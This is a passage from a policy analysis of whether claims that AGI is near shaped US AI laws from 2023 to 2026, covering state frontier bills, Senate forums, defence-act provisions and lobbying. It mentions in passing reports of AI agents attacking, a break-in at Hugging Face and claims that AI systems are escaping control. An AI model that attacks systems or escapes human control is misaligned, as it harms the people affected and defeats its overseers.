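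| Preemption by executive order, 2025–26 | Few; Krishnan said AGI was not imminent | A president cannot void state law | Trump: a race with adversaries, and 50 state regimes | Order signed; states kept legislating |
| Federal bills, 2026 | Sanders, Amodei, OpenAI | The race with China; one national rule | Sponsors: AI systems are already escaping control | No frontier law by December |

Governors in three states signed frontier AI laws that rely mainly on disclosure, though Illinois also requires audits. No governor signed either of the two bills that would have made it illegal to release a dangerous model without changes to the bill. SB 53 also drew on companies' test reports, while SB 1047 had drawn on forecasts. One possible explanation is that bills pass when they are based on reported capabilities and require only disclosure.

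New York helps to separate the effect of better evidence from the effect of milder demands. Bores and Gounardes could cite the same warning from OpenAI in June and in December 2025, but Hochul accepted only the milder text. The stricter version failed despite the better evidence, so how much a bill demanded of companies probably mattered more. California is less informative because between 2024 and 2025 the evidence improved, the demands shrank, and Newsom received a report from experts he had chosen.

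Utah is an exception to this pattern. Fiefia's HB 286 would mostly have required disclosure, and the case for it rested on a harm that had already happened, but it failed after the White House objected. Modest bills are evidently easier to pass, but being modest isn't enough when powerful people oppose any state law at all.

The opponents' influence on what bills say is much easier to document. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists thirteen ways legislators narrowed that bill "to address opposition concerns". The nearest equivalent for supporters is that the committee used OpenAI's and Google's warnings to justify making companies disclose their danger thresholds.

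### Two years of attention in the Senate

The Senate of 2023 and 2024 is a good test of whether attention alone produces a law. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, set up the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group with Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young. In the summer of 2023 they held three briefings, including the first classified briefing for all senators solely on AI. That autumn they held nine "Insight Forums" with more than 150 experts and invited every senator. Wagstaff (2025), in slides for a talk on AI in Congress, describes the subject of the eighth forum, "Safeguarding Against AI Risks", as "risks and doomsday scenarios".

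In May 2024 the four senators published a 31-page policy roadmap. Its introduction lists "potential doomsday scenarios" among the risks, but its most concrete request is for at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defence. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) reprints the roadmap's passage on AGI. In it, the senators acknowledged that people did not agree on what AGI meant, and asked committees to define it, work out how likely and how dangerous it would be, and base a policy on the answers. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) reported that the roadmap and its supporting material mentioned existential risk only once.

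House leaders also appointed twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats to a task force on AI, which published a 253-page report with 85 recommendations at the end of 2024, according to NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*. Congress passed no general law on frontier models that year or in the next two.

This test is not entirely fair to the people giving the warnings, because only one of the nine forums was about extreme risks, the two parties each controlled one chamber, and Schumer's group left the drafting to committees with other priorities. But the warnings had a sympathetic majority leader, sponsors from both parties and a private audience of senators, which is more than most causes get. The result was one passage asking committees to look into AGI, so warning that AGI is near is not enough to produce a law.

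### Bills that name AGI or superintelligence

Members of Congress began to address advanced AI more directly in 2025. On June 25, six days before the Senate removed the moratorium, Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, showed a House committee a clip from *The Matrix*. He described the film's rogue army as a form of AGI, a technology he said China was making "an all-out push to dominate" (U.S. Congress, 2025). Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, thought the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many members. Krishnamoorthi was planning an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to share human values and obey the laws that apply to people.

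In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which has not become law. It would create a testing programme in the Energy Department and bar developers from releasing the most advanced systems unless they take part. The programme would also help Congress judge whether AI might reach superintelligence or escape human control. The bill matches the warnings of the senators' witnesses much more closely than the 2023 framework did, which covered high-risk AI in general.

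A provision on AGI did become law that December, in the annual defence act. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 2604* (2025) dates the original proposal to July 31. According to Congress Docket's *S. 2604*, it would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon, chaired by the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported that House and Senate negotiators put a similar body into their compromise text but called it the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee".

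The provision, section 1535, became law on December 18. It required the Pentagon to set up the committee by April 1, 2026, and requires a report to Congress by January 31, 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The members are senior defence officials. ETO's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4* describes their task as forecasting how AI will develop, assessing what adversaries are doing, and writing policies for systems that approach AGI. Lawfare points out that Congress still did not define AGI, which was the first thing the Senate roadmap had asked for.

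Section 1535 is the best example of the idea of AGI getting into a federal statute. Congress probably would not have ordered a study of AGI due in about a year unless somebody thought AGI might come fairly soon. If Anthropic's forecast to the White House was right, the report will be due at about the time powerful AI arrives. But the provision was easy to pass because it puts no duty on any company, suits both people who fear AGI and people who want the United States to build it first, and was one section of a very large bill that Congress passes every year.

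Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which Brad Carson heads, counts the committee as a success in *Five AI policy wins in the NDAA*. ARI also says it helped a neighbouring provision, on how the Pentagon assesses AI models, survive negotiations between the House and Senate. That may be true, but advocacy groups tend to claim as much credit as they can to impress donors.

### What studies of Congress have found

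Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six hearings that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She sorted passages by theme and found that senators often took up three of the technology industry's ideas: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies building it serve American values.

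Leach also noticed that senators tended to drop the witnesses' qualifications. Altman said OpenAI hoped its tools would "one day" help cure cancer, but that its current systems could not. Blumenthal later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". He also quoted the shortest timeline estimate and left out the hedges. Senators may therefore have made some forecasts sound more certain than the witnesses did.

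Her study has several weaknesses as evidence of influence. She gives representative quotations but no counts, so a reader can't tell how common each idea was or how often anyone mentioned AGI. She also overstates when she says that Blumenthal would not consider limiting the power of AI companies, since he was promoting a licensing regime at the time. A study of these hearings can show which ideas senators repeated, but not whether those ideas affected a law, because the hearings did not lead to one.

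*What Washington says about AGI* used one language model to search for public statements on AI by every member of Congress in January 2026 and another to score how seriously each member took AGI. About 20 members, roughly 4% of Congress, scored highly. The search found no substantial statements on AI from 151 members. The post names 21 members, evenly split between the parties apart from Sanders, and seven of them talked mainly about beating China.

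The author calls the scores noisy, and some of the entries are doubtful. One representative is listed for saying that AI will be among the century's most consequential technologies, which someone could believe without expecting AGI. Even if the true number were twice as high, too few members talked about AGI in public to win a vote by themselves. Belief in near AGI therefore probably affects which bills are written more than which ones pass, since the 21 include Hawley, Blumenthal, Sanders and Krishnamoorthi, as well as Don Beyer and Nathaniel Moran, two of the three chairs of the AI safety caucus that House members formed in November 2026.

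NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, looked for divisions between the parties. Its reporter sorted 256 members by their statements and bills, emailed every member to check, interviewed ten and got written replies from 38 more. Nearly 70% of the Republicans seemed generally positive about AI, and nearly 60% of the Democrats generally critical. The Democratic figure is uncertain because NOTUS moved a dozen Democrats out of the "critical" group after their press officers objected that their views were more nuanced, which lowered the share by about nine percentage points.

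A House roundtable in April 2026 provides a smaller sample of members' worries. According to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from Rep. Min's office, members asked about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, AI-made pornographic images of real people, military systems that might refuse to use lethal force, and the energy AI consumes. Most of these problems already exist or could arise without AGI.

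The only experiment on legislators, reported in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), predates ChatGPT. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff sent each of about 7,300 state legislators one of six emails, chosen at random. Some told a story, such as growing competition with China or the arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave expert information, and a control email gave only basic facts about the organisation sending it. Stories raised engagement by 30% over the control email, about as much as expert information did. Engagement meant clicking on a link or signing up for a webinar, not voting for a bill.

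Schiff and Schiff also found that stories about social harm, such as a wrongful arrest, interested legislators of both parties as much as stories about economic or geopolitical rivalry, such as a race with China. They did not test a story about AGI, but the result is a reason to doubt that forecasts are especially effective with lawmakers.

Lobbyists may have made lawmakers less worried. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* quotes a 2024 press report that described a loose campaign led by IBM and Meta and joined by Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch. Its members argued that AI was mainly a business opportunity and that strict safety rules would hand the American lead to China. The reporters believed the campaign had already got key lawmakers to tone down their warnings. IBM was also telling Congress not to license advanced AI, according to Roll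 Call. If the reporters were right, the argument about China helped to block federal licensing, but their evidence was a change in how some lawmakers talked. Federal lobbying disclosures cannot settle the question, because companies have to report what they spent and which bills they lobbied on, but not what they said.

### Other explanations

Concern about child safety explains much of what Congress has done about AI. The House passed the Take It Down Act, against sexual images published without consent, by 409 to 2. JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026* reports that the Senate has passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue. Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026) report in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* that a House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills on online harms to children that month. Concern about children also helped defeat the moratorium.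 It explains the state frontier laws less well, because SB 53 does not specifically protect children.

Federalism best explains why preemption has run into trouble. Republicans who favor light regulation still objected to Washington taking powers from their states. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, said that "an executive order can't block states" and that his state would keep regulating AI. But the principle of states' rights doesn't determine what a state law should contain.

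The effect of donor money is harder to assess. Leading the Future, the largest super PAC opposed to state AI rules, did not exist until August 2025, so it cannot have caused the veto of SB 1047 or the Senate's vote on the moratorium. It could have affected almost every later decision. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told NOTUS that the industry's election spending "obviously affects members of Congress". That is plausible, although by 2026 Anthropic was funding the other side.

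Party control fits the differences between states well, since the three states with frontier laws all have Democratic governors and Utah is Republican. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told NOTUS that bipartisan work in Congress suffered when Trump chose a hands-off approach. But party control cannot explain why one bill failed in California in 2024 and the next passed in 2025, since Democrats ran the state in both years.

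Public opinion has a similar limitation. Rep. Lieu's office cites research from Johns Hopkins University in which nearly 80% of people wanted guardrails on AI in medical care and therapy. Support that broad makes it safer to vote for some kind of rule, but it doesn't explain why legislators picked one kind over another. (Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, also said he could not name a law with AI guardrails that House Republican leaders had passed that term, which overlooks the Take It Down Act.)

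Members of both parties cite the race with China on both sides of a bill, so that argument can't be what decides their votes. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026) called it "routine" when Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in January 2026 that the country was in an "AI arms race". Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, worried that the phrase was already losing its force.

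The incidents of 2026 changed federal politics a good deal, and more clearly than any forecast had. Previews of Anthropic's Mythos model raised concern about how quickly attackers might exploit software flaws. By early May, the press was reporting that the Trump administration, which had dismissed talk of imminent AGI, was considering requiring developers to get clearance before releasing some models. A senior economic adviser compared the requirement to drug approval, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Trump settled for voluntary reviews in June.

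The break-in at Hugging Face probably had a similar effect in Congress. The emergency power to stop a model, which the June draft had lacked, appeared in the FRONTIER Act less than two weeks after the attack. The sponsors may have been working on it already, but the timing suggests that the break-in helped. The incidents cannot explain the state laws, because California and New York had finished theirs by March, and Pritzker signed Illinois's on July 6, days before OpenAI's agents attacked.

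A scandal also helped chip export controls gain support. Anthropic had asked for tighter controls in 2025, partly because it expected powerful AI soon. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 the leaders of both parties in the House backed adding chip restrictions to the next defence bill, after an Nvidia customer was accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

### How much influence is likely in each fight

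The claims made at the Senate hearings may have influenced what the senators proposed, but the record shows no effect on the law. Blumenthal repeated the shortest dates when he called for legislation, and he and Hawley later wrote a bill about superintelligence. But Blumenthal was already listing licences as a possible rule in July 2023, and he said in 2024 that he would not believe anyone who told him not to worry.

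Claims of imminence probably helped SB 1047 reach the governor's desk. No model had yet caused any of the harms in the bill. It is hard to believe that Wiener would have spent a year on it, or that 48 members of the Assembly would have voted for it, if they had thought models capable of those harms were 30 years away. They only had to believe that the danger was fairly close, not that it would arrive by a precise date. Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe but vetoed the bill anyway, so there is no sign that the claims affected the final result.

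OpenAI's forecast may have helped produce the moratorium that House Republicans proposed, since the company had linked AGI to preemption two months earlier. But the proposal was much broader than what OpenAI had requested, and many companies wanted relief from state laws for ordinary commercial reasons. Nothing shows that a timeline influenced the vote to remove the moratorium. Amodei used a timeline to argue against it in a newspaper, while the senators who led the amendment talked about children, artists and consumers.

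Companies' warnings about capabilities they expected within months probably influenced SB 53. Newsom's experts relied on them, and a committee cited them to justify a clause that is now law. Forecasts of AGI appear in the committee's background material, but no clause depended on them.

The case that these claims changed the law is weaker in New York. Bores and Gounardes used OpenAI's warning to promote the RAISE Act, and the warning may have won votes in June 2025. Hochul then removed the ban on dangerous releases, the provision that mattered most if the warning was right.

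There is no evidence that any timeline influenced Trump's order against state AI laws. The order gives a race with adversaries as a reason, so the race argument probably mattered, but the order attaches no finish line or date to that race. Krishnan's announcement that AGI was not imminent may have made it easier for officials to leave catastrophic risks out of their plans, though nobody has said so. The White House gave no reason for opposing the Utah bill, and in Illinois Pritzker blamed Congress.

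Claims of imminence probably had the most influence on the federal bills of 2026. In September, Klobuchar, Cruz and the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, were negotiating a bill on AI safety. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, people familiar with the talks said the bill was motivated largely by the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher. Coxon warned that the race to build self-improving AI might end in human extinction. This is unusually direct evidence of influence, and it involves Cruz, who had spent the previous summer trying to suspend state AI laws. But the sources were anonymous, and the break-in two months earlier and OpenAI's lobbying for federal rules may also have influenced the bill.

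They also thought it was the only realistic chance of passing a safety bill before the midterm elections. Six days after their account appeared, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance was almost gone.
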